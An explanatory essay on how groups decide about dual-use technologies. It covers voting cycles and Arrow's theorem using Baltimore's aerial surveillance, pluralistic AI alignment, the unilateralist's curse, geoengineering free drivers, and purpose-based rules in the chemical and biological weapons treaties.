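The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that, given these results, it makes no sense to say that laws should express the will of the people. He has a point about the three blocs, because the city as a whole has no preferred policy that a better vote would discover. But the council can still decide fairly, for instance by fixing the order of votes before anyone knows whom it will favour.

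### Ways out and what they cost

One way out is to drop independence and use voters' whole rankings. In Jean-Charles de Borda's method, each voter gives three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 are in the security group, 35 in the liberties group and 25 in the business group. A ban wins with 210 points, ahead of police only with 205 and open sale with 185, although 65 voters rank police only above a ban.

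Under this method, voters can gain by lying about their preferences. If ten security voters falsely rank a ban last, its score falls to 200 and the police-only policy wins, though no voter has changed which of those two policies they rank higher. If all 40 did the same, the tactic would backfire, and open sale, the policy they really like least, would win with 225.

Scoring policies by how strongly people feel is more attractive than ranking them, since a ranking doesn't distinguish mild dislike from horror. Suppose each bloc scores the policies out of 10. The security bloc gives police-only use 10, a ban 4 and open sale 0. The liberties bloc gives a ban 10, open sale 3 and police-only use 0. The business bloc gives open sale 10, police-only use 6 and a ban 0. Police-only use wins with 16 points, against 14 for a ban and 13 for open sale. But if members of the liberties bloc care twice as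 much as the others, their scores should count double, and a ban wins with 24.

Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's feelings. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Money offers a common scale, but it gives more weight to richer residents.

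Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a gentler version in which voters grade each option with words such as "good" or "poor" and the highest median grade wins. This method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, and late in life Arrow accepted that grades allow possibilities his framework had excluded. But voters have to mean the same thing by the words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters' thresholds for each grade may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's applies again. People who disagree about whether recording is itself a harm may well disagree about what counts as "poor".

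Legislators have long traded votes to account for how strongly they feel about different issues. Suppose the business bloc badly wants a tax cut for downtown shops. The security bloc offers to vote for the cut if business gives up on open sale and supports police only, which then beats both its rivals. But the liberties bloc can offer business the same tax cut together with open sale, which liberties prefers to police only. Security can then offer to support liberties in voting for a ban, and the cycle starts again, now among packages of policies. Trades also impose costs on people outside the deal, in this case whoever pays for the tax cut. Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that a series of trades, each good for the two who make it, can leave every member of a legislature worse off.

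The council could also draw one voter's ballot at random and adopt that person's first choice. Voters would then have no reason to lie about their preferences, and each bloc's chance of getting its first choice would equal its share of the vote. But with the same 100 voters, open sale has a 25% chance of winning even though 75 of them would rather have a ban, and a compromise that everyone ranks second has no chance. People accept lotteries for allocating scarce school places, but they would probably be less happy to use one to decide who can look up their past movements.

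The last way out depends on the opinions people hold. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black studied options that can be arranged on a line, such as how many days the police may keep images. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone has a favourite point on the line and likes other options less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. If the middle voter wants 45 days, that option beats keeping no images because everyone who wants a longer period also prefers it, and it beats a year with the votes of those who want a shorter one.

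The three blocs can't use this method. With three options, preferences are single-peaked only if nobody ranks the middle option last. Security ranks open sale last, liberties ranks police only last, and business ranks a ban last, so no policy can go in the middle. The council could remove one policy from the list, but whoever chose which one to remove would have the same power as the chair.

### How often cycles happen

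If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, they would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. The figure approaches 9% as the number of people grows, and it rises with the number of options. People don't pick their opinions at random, though. In 2003, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues showed that cycles in large electorates are most likely when rankings are random, unless the population's opinions already form a cycle, as those of the three blocs do. His later work with surveys and ballots found little sign of such populations.

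Election data support the same conclusion. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates and finds that all but two had a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that the method these elections used almost always picked that winner.

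Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of rankings. *BallotRank* finds that only about 74% of 22,309 polls that people ran on a free website had one, though some of the rest may have been ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wide collection that includes Formula 1 races and the Tour de France. In 86% of cases, one option beat every other, and in another 8%, some option tied at least one rival and lost to none. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to at least one other, which can happen only if there is a cycle. Among rankings of cities, that share was about 35%.

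Votes on policies are harder to study, because legislators rarely write down full rankings. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) went through every serious example of a cycle in the literature and concluded that cycles and agenda control are not frequent or harmful enough to worry supporters of democracy. In one example, the US House of Representatives considered a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax for the Revenue Act of 1932. A political scientist had claimed that a majority opposed each tax, but Mackie pointed out that a majority had voted for the excise tax. By Mackie's account, Riker first held that cycles were common but seldom detected, and later conceded that they were quite rare unless someone contrived them.

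Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* argues that cycles being rare would not answer Riker. That seems right about the principle that laws should express the will of the people, since a principle of legitimacy ought to apply whatever people want. A city council has more reason to care how likely cycles are, and they are unlikely in elections for office. But uses of a technology often don't differ along a left-right line the way candidates usually do.

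### Whether talking it over helps

People might be able to build such a line through discussion, because they would only have to agree on what the disagreement is about, not on what to do. For example, people arguing about electricity might come to see coal, gas and wind as points on a scale from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. Each could then have a different favourite without any risk of a cycle. Nuclear power would be harder to place, because some people fear it for reasons unrelated to cost or smoke.

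List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls. In each one, organisers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent them balanced briefing papers. Participants then spent a weekend talking in small groups and questioning competing experts, after which they answered the interview questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity in Texas, the monarchy in Britain and Australia, and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut, and each had between 132 and 343 participants.

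The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, and found that it rose by 10 percentage points on average. The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, came in a discussion of how towns around New Haven should share property taxes, a question with an obvious scale from local control to compulsory sharing. Half the New Haven participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the airport first. In both groups, the change on taxes came mostly during the tax discussion, which suggests that the discussion caused it.

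Participants' first choices became more scattered on nine of the thirteen issues, so they did not simply come to agree. The rise was also larger among those who knew more at the end (15 points versus 5), so they were probably doing more than copying politicians they liked.

On the three issues that were already well known, however, the average change was slightly negative. The better-informed participants moved 8 points towards a common line, while the less informed moved 11 points away from it. Disputes over dual-use technology tend to become well known just when a city or a parliament has to decide them. A weekend of discussion would probably have helped Baltimore more in 2015, before the secret flights, than in 2020.

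Ingham finds no solid evidence that deliberation prevents cycles. In computer simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), deliberation didn't always improve a group's preferences, and could make them worse when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. The polls had no cycles for deliberation to remove. All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, including one on which fewer than a quarter of participants fitted the best line. The winner changed over the weekend on eight of the issues.

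### How much use, and by whom

The three policies in Baltimore can be ordered by how many people they let consult the footage, from a ban through police only to open sale. The preferences of security and business fit this order, but those of liberties don't, because it prefers both a ban and open sale to police only. If its members cared only about how many people could look, they would rank police only second, and it would then beat both other policies. But they also care about who can look, which creates the cycle.

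Many dual-use questions mix these two concerns. A government may want no country to enrich uranium, but still prefer letting every country do so to letting only its rivals do so. A resident may object more to selective access than to access for everyone or for no one. Discussion could remove the cycle by persuading such people to think only about quantity, but they would have to drop their main objection.

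The difficulty gets worse when a policy can vary continuously in two ways. Each policy can be drawn as a point on a map, with one direction showing how much the planes film and the other how widely the operator shares the images. Suppose three voters have favourite points that form a triangle, and each prefers policies nearer to their own. No policy can lie on all three sides of the triangle, so every policy is away from at least one side. Moving it straight towards that side brings it closer to the voters at both ends, who can outvote the third. Every policy therefore loses to another. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that, except in unusually symmetrical cases, an agenda-setter can lead honest voters from any point on such a map to any other through a series of votes.

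Politicians sometimes create a second concern on purpose. When the US House of Representatives debated federal money for building schools in 1956, Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed denying it to states that kept their schools segregated. The House adopted his amendment and then voted down the amended bill. Riker believed that most members preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended bill. Mackie rejects this reading, but if Riker was right, opponents of the spending could defeat it by shifting the debate to which schools should receive the money.

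Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1979 that legislatures can avoid moving endlessly from one policy to another by voting on one question at a time. Baltimore's council might first vote on whether the planes may fly, then on who may have the images. Members would foresee that open sale would win the second vote, so the security and liberties factions would vote for a ban in the first. The ban would be stable, but it would result from how the council divided the question, since allowing only the police to have the images would have beaten a ban in a direct vote.

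Disputes over dual-use technology are therefore plausibly more likely to cycle than mayoral elections. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the Texas electricity polls, which also mixed several concerns, count somewhat against it. Even without a cycle, whoever writes the list of options has a good deal of power, because a Condorcet winner can't win if it is left off the list. Baltimore's Board of Estimates voted on one contract with one company, so a resident who wanted the planes used only with a judge's warrant had no such option to support.

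### One AI system for people who disagree

A council sets policy for one city, but a company that runs a chatbot may adopt a single policy for millions of users in many countries, who want conflicting things from it. For example, a detective, a reporter and a jealous husband might all ask the chatbot to trace a car through a set of aerial photographs.

Developers often train these systems on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. They fit a score to each answer so that higher-scoring answers usually win. Suppose the three blocs compare answers that recommend a ban, police-only use and open sale. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds with the other. In the standard model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. Fitting this cycle would require three gaps of log 2 in the same direction,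 but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The trained system would treat the policies as equally good, which none of the blocs believes.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which this kind of training flattened people's judgments. Over two years, participants from 30 community organisations suggested 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project gathered 37,710 comparisons of images and used majority voting to turn judgments on several criteria into a single preferred image. People liked the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral verdict can hide disagreement.

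Researchers on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to preserve such disagreement. Mushkani lists three approaches from earlier work. An "Overton" system presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable system adopts whichever perspective the user asks for, and a distributional system gives each answer about as often as people in the population would. These approaches suit opinions better than actions. A chatbot can explain three views about surveillance, but it must either trace the car or refuse. If users can steer it, the person asking decides and the driver has no say. If it matches the population, it again chooses at random, tracing the car for some people and refusing others.

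Spizzirri (2026) makes a more general objection in *The Specification Trap*. A developer who doesn't want to rank values can keep a set of compromises, none of which is better than another on every value. But when the system acts, it has to follow one of them. Spizzirri argues that choosing one requires an arbitrary tie-break, a human decision every time (impractical for a system with so many users), or a hidden form of the weighting the developer wanted to avoid.

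This objection is correct and applies to councils too, but it is less damaging than it sounds. A value pluralist such as Berlin can accept that people may settle on a weighting while denying that any single one is correct. A weighting that a known body chose in public and can change is better than one that nobody knows about. Spizzirri's paper mainly criticises sets of values that developers fix and then stop revising, and it leaves open whether anyone can build the more adaptive systems it favours.

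Other writers focus on who chooses. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still serve one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix's example is crime-prediction software, which the communities it affects most have the least chance to correct. Mushkani similarly distinguishes variety in a system's answers from people's influence over its categories and voting rules, and proposes a framework, not yet validated, for auditing that influence.

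Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a society needs common goals. They think societies hold together because they have ways to resolve conflicts, and that aiming for alignment may let one group impose its values on others. They want AI systems to follow the norms of each setting, so that a comedy writer's assistant can say things that a kindergarten's can't. This helps when each group can have its own version, but it helps less with the aerial photographs, because the driver lives in the same city as the people who want to trace her, and a permissive version affects her even if she never uses it.

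## What happens when one actor goes ahead alone

Holding a vote on a technology makes sense only if everyone waits for the result. With many technologies, one member of the group can act alone, so the outcome depends on whoever is most willing to act. One laboratory can publish a method that nine others have decided to withhold, and one country could dim the sunlight for every other country.

### The unilateralist's curse

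In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences or make a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one well-meaning member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a risky step alone, somebody will take such steps too often, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

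Suppose n actors could each take a step with true value V, which measures how much good it does for everyone. None of them knows V, so each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If V is negative, each actor has some chance p of overestimating it enough to act. The chance that all n hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

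Suppose the step's true value, V, is −1, and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if she overestimates the value by more than 1, so p, the probability that she goes ahead, is about 0.16. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 58% with five actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. If the step is twice as harmful, the chance is still 21% with ten actors and 90% with a hundred.

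The errors don't cancel out, because only the highest estimate matters. The average of five estimates will usually be close to −1, but the highest of the five will on average be about +0.16. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same problem in auctions, known as the winner's curse. The winner may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

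The opposite mistake, in which no one takes a beneficial step, is rare. If the step is worth +1, five actors will all fail to take it only if every one of them badly underestimates its value, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. Virologists who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one of ten acts may be little higher than the chance that a single virologist does.

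Bostrom and colleagues also give historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many others could have done so before him. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published an explanation. Probably only four governments had known the secret, and each had kept it. The American government had obtained a court order against the magazine, but stopping one publisher was little use while others could publish, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much of the same information.

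### How well-meaning actors can hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good who could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, just enough that the group no longer acts too often or too rarely.

The obvious way to do this is for the actors to share their evidence and average their estimates, which cancels out most of the errors. But they may not know who else is able to act, and sharing the evidence is sometimes dangerous, as with the HIV discovery. They may also still disagree after hearing all the same evidence.

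An actor can correct her own estimate without talking to anyone. Her decision makes a difference only if everybody else holds back, so she should estimate what the step is probably worth given that all the others have considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for steps whose true values are themselves normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Two actors should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above about 1. With four actors, using this threshold instead of zero cuts the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. They still take a step worth +1 about 94% of the time. But few people could do this calculation for a real decision, because they would have to guess how many others could act and how inaccurate everyone's estimates tend to be.

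People can also keep their opinions and agree not to act on them. They could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they can't vote, follow the result they would expect. Even letting only the tallest person decide would help. American microbiologists held back together in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms.

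For five actors with the same kind of errors as before, the chances are:

| Rule | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Useful step (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may block | 0.01% | 42% |

History gives some reason to doubt the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly support conformity.

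"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. It also suggests that people in the past may have been too deferential, so the curse usefully pushed them the other way. If so, the principle of conformity suits some fields better than others. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they have less deference for the curse to offset.

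In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful. For example, mafia bosses who defer to one another will hold their cartel together longer, which is bad for everyone else.

### When the actors want different things

Everyone in the model wants the same thing, so an actor who takes a harmful step has made a mistake by his own standards. The physicist Joseph Rotblat thought he had made such a mistake. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and helped to start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

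The staff of *The Progressive* may have misjudged how much their article would help other countries build a bomb. But they also objected to a small elite controlling nuclear policy, and the silence of four governments was not evidence against that objection.

Suppose instead that nobody makes errors, but the step is worth different amounts to different people, and these amounts vary around −1 exactly as the estimates did. With five people able to act, there is still a 58% chance that at least one of them wants to. But that person is right about what the step is worth to her, and would do the same with perfect information. The others' reluctance gives her no reason to lower her estimate, because it reflects only what they want.

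When people disagree about what is good, it also becomes unclear whether they act alone "too often". Bostrom and colleagues can say that they do because V measures the common good, and their actors disagree only about its size. Without that shared standard, somebody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss before calling the step a mistake. The people who lose still have a complaint, but their complaint may be that the actor had no right to decide for them, even if she judged the consequences correctly.

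Real disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use edited human embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists who wanted to prevent disease had held back because of the risks, which should have made him doubt his own estimate of those risks. The views of people who opposed any editing of embryos were not evidence about whether it was safe.

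Some of the remedies still work when values differ. Discussion can correct factual errors and show people what they disagree about, and it may help them reach a deal. Correcting one's own estimate helps only with questions of fact. Imagining a vote does little, since someone who goes ahead against others' wishes often already knows she would lose.

Laws and real votes can still stop an actor whose aims differ from the group's, but she needs a different reason to accept them. In the table, an actor who shares the group's aims makes the right choice 84% of the time alone and 97% of the time when she defers to a majority, so deferring serves her aims. An actor with different aims gives something up whenever she defers to a majority that wants the opposite. She may defer anyway because others do the same when they lose, because she thinks the people affected have a right to decide, or because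 she would otherwise go to prison. These reasons are separate from the case for the principle of conformity, which is that the group will make fewer mistakes.

Who has a vote also matters more when people have different interests, because leaving some of them out means ignoring what happens to them. A few well-informed voters may be enough when everybody is estimating the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of three actors, two of whom favour a step that would affect millions of people, almost all of them opposed. They also note that limiting the vote to those able to act would exclude people who never developed that ability because they thought the step was a bad idea, leaving mainly enthusiasts to vote.

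### When one actor can block

The problem is reversed when a step needs everyone's consent, because one actor can then block a useful step. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. In the model, five people who each have a veto approve a useful step only 42% of the time, and ten people only 18% of the time.

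The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have such a veto. Bostrom and colleagues think some vetoes reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest estimates of the common good. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because governments usually defend both in the same way. In 2011, for instance, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks.

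Sometimes actors clearly differ in their values. Four European countries build the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, and Britain needed Germany's consent to sell more of them to Saudi Arabia. Germany refused for years because of the war in Yemen and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and gave way only in January 2024. Britain was unlikely to persuade Germany with better information about the aircraft.

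A veto can also be a right worth protecting, depending on whom it affects. A patient who refuses an experimental treatment decides only for herself. But a single Baltimore resident with the power to ground the surveillance planes would have decided for the whole city, as the police did when they flew the planes in secret in 2016. Requiring some larger number of people to agree gives results between those of letting anyone act, where the most eager person sets the policy, and letting anyone block, where the most reluctant person does.

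### The free driver

Sometimes one actor can decide for everyone how much of a technology to use. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) gives the example of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the planet's surface by about half a degree for a year or two. Spraying the particles from aircraft might cost around $8 billion a year, so even a medium-sized country could pay for it alone.

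Free riders enjoy a benefit such as cleaner air but leave others to pay for it, so society gets too little of it. Weitzman's "free driver" causes the opposite problem. The technology is so cheap that anyone can afford to use it, and some people get far more of it than they want. A country that wants more cooling can add particles to the atmosphere, but a country that wants less can't easily take them out. The amount therefore rises until the country that wants the most cooling is satisfied.

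Suppose five countries of equal size want cooling levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. They will get 10, although four of them want 3 or less. Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that each unit too much is three times as bad as each unit too little. The total loss is then 102 at level 10, compared with 16 for no cooling and 15 at level 1, which is the best choice. He proposes that countries vote on the level, with a three-quarters majority needed to raise it, which would produce level 1 here. However, he admits he has no good answer to why countries would agree to such a vote.

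Better information would stop the person who acts by mistake in the unilateralist's curse, but it might only help the free driver achieve its aim faster, because the free driver already knows what it wants.

Weitzman's result depends on the assumption that others can't undo what the free driver does. Lockley (2019), in *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering*, warns that countries might respond to unwanted cooling by deliberately warming the planet. Weitzman accepts that if anyone could freely reverse the cooling, nobody could predict its final level.

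Released software is hard to withdraw because people can keep copying it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email strongly. It soon spread abroad. US prosecutors investigated him for about three years over possible breaches of export rules, then dropped the case in 1996. By then no government could recall the program, so officials who wanted the public to have weaker encryption had to accept the strength Zimmermann preferred.

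### Competition and technologies nobody chose

A free driver wants the result it brings about, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition can also spread technologies whose overall effects nobody chose. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed with an old saying that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it, and said that competition does the forcing. Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. But if one of them uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

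Suppose two countries would both prefer a world without autonomous weapons to one where both have them. Each would gain an advantage by being the only one to have them, and each most fears being the only one without them. Given what the other might do, it is reasonable for each government to build them. Both will then do so, and both will end up worse off than if neither had.

Dafoe thinks the spread of farming may have made many people worse off. The health and welfare of the typical person probably declined between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. But farmers could feed more people, and therefore more soldiers, from the same land. Groups that preferred hunting and gathering often couldn't keep the land they needed.

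This view is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Some earlier determinists, such as Langdon Winner, wrote as if technology had a will of its own. Later sociologists replied that a close look at how a technology developed reveals only people making decisions, and that even the bicycle could have turned out differently. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. People decide how to design a particular machine, but over long periods competition influences which machines stay in use.

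Critics also say that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from trying to change course and gives the people building a technology an excuse. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need to know where the system will resist change, so they can direct their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

Competitive pressure varies. In the seventeenth century Japan's rulers brought gunmaking under tight control. With few foreign enemies in reach, they could let their firearms fall behind those of Europe for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan soon began to modernise its weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many others could build them, but most of these have allies to protect them or see little to gain. A treaty can also reduce the pressure if it convinces each side that its rival is holding back, and inspections can help with this. Simply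 asking one side to show restraint is much less likely to work, because it may lose by agreeing.

### Powers to stop everyone

If someone will always go ahead, society could try to make it impossible for anyone to do so. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers how far this prevention might have to go. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb at home by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Before physicists studied the question, nobody could have been sure that making a bomb would be much harder than that.

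The formula for the curse shows that the risk could be high even if almost everyone behaved well. If a million people could each make such a bomb, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that somebody would use one that year is about 63%. A majority vote against using the bomb wouldn't prevent this, because someone who wants to kill millions won't defer to it.

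Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing harm, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that if it is, the world may need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, while software and officials watch for signs of danger.

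Bostrom recognises that a tyrant could misuse such a system, which makes it a dual-use technology itself. A camera that can show someone making a weapon can also show someone organising a strike. Baltimore's police kept much cruder images, in which each person was a single pixel, for longer than promised.

The same arithmetic applies to the system itself. Suppose about 190 states each ran their own version, and each had an independent 1% chance per decade of falling under rulers who used it to stay in power permanently. The chance of this happening in at least one state within ten years would be about 85%. A single global system would not multiply the risk in this way, but if such rulers took control of it, nobody outside it would be left to resist.

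Bostrom can reply that losing civilisation would be worse than running these risks, and that governments could prepare a system and switch it on only when they needed it. But a system kept ready would also be very useful to someone planning a coup. His argument is most persuasive for a technology that anyone can make from ordinary materials and that has no narrower point of control. Real nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that few people can produce, so inspectors can monitor enrichment plants and reactors rather than the whole population. Synthetic DNA may offer a similar point of control as long as most people who want it have to order it from a company.

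## Rules that allow a technology and forbid some purposes

Inspectors can monitor uranium at its source because few people can enrich it. They can't do this with chlorine, which soldiers used as a weapon in 1915 and waterworks use to disinfect drinking water. For substances like chlorine, governments have often banned a purpose without restricting the substance itself. This gives people who fear the weapon a law against it without taking the ordinary uses away from those who want them.

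### The general purpose criterion

Two arms treaties take this approach. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In Article I, they promise never to develop, make, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such germs or toxins.

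The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar test in Article II. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this kind of rule a general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against poisons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. The text is on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty.

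Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory needs a permitted purpose to keep a toxic chemical such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. Research on cancer drugs is a permitted purpose, and it justifies keeping a few milligrams but not several kilograms. The amount matters a great deal in practice because an outsider can check it more easily than an intention. But the treaty has no general figure for how much is too much, and Costanzi, Crowley and Dando (2023), in *The CWC Schedules*, asked governments to develop guidelines on amounts.

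Defining weapons by purpose covers chemicals that a list would miss. Sellers of recreational drugs have often evaded a list of banned substances by altering a molecule slightly, but a government can't evade the ban on chemical weapons by doing this with a nerve agent. In March 2018, attackers in England used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, did not yet include Novichoks, but the poison was still a chemical weapon. Inspectors use the schedules to know what to look for, and according to the OPCW (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Governments added Novichoks to them only in November 2019, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports.

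In *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, Costanzi (2023) regards this coverage of future weapons as one of the treaty's main strengths. The biological treaty also covers future weapons. In August 2026, the chairman of talks on that treaty drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. Article I, as written, forbids a state to make such a virus as a weapon but allows a company to use the same methods to develop a treatment.

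### Inferring a purpose

Nobody can observe a purpose directly. Chlorine meant for an attack looks the same as chlorine meant for a waterworks until somebody loads it into a bomb. After rockets carrying sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of declared agents and ingredients. It kept its chlorine, which it needed for clean water, and most of the chemical attacks that followed used chlorine.

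Costanzi still counts Syria as a success for the treaty. He cites figures from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin: 38 attacks killed 1,444 people before Syria joined, and 311 attacks killed 517 people afterwards. He attributes the lower death toll to the destruction of the declared stockpile. However, the great majority of the earlier deaths occurred at Ghouta, and the threat of American air strikes may also have discouraged another attack on that scale. Even so, chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, so losing the sarin probably saved lives.

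Equipment, like chemicals, often has both permitted and forbidden uses. When Switzerland joined the biological weapons treaty, it reserved the right to decide which devices counted as designed for biological warfare, since hardly any serve only that purpose. The United States objected that the treaty covered items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that they were intended for the forbidden one. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, few weapons or devices meet that description.

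Allowing work for protection causes the most trouble, because people who want to defend against a weapon have good reason to make some of it. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment on the open market. American officials said they wanted to know how the bomblet worked and how easily terrorists could build such a factory. Critics pointed out that the part of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covering weapons and delivery devices has no exception for protective work. The officials may well have been honest, but the American government almost certainly would not have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

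### Inspectors for chemicals, none for germs

The chemical treaty reduces this doubt by making states describe their peaceful activities, then sending people to compare the description with the factory. Each state declares the sites that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. The stricter schedules cover chemicals with fewer ordinary uses, and inspectors give less warning before visiting those sites. The notice periods come from India's National Authority for the CWC, the office that receives inspectors there:

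| Category | Example and ordinary use | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin (almost none) | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol (inks and dyes) | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene (plastics) | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | A wide range of products | 120 hours |

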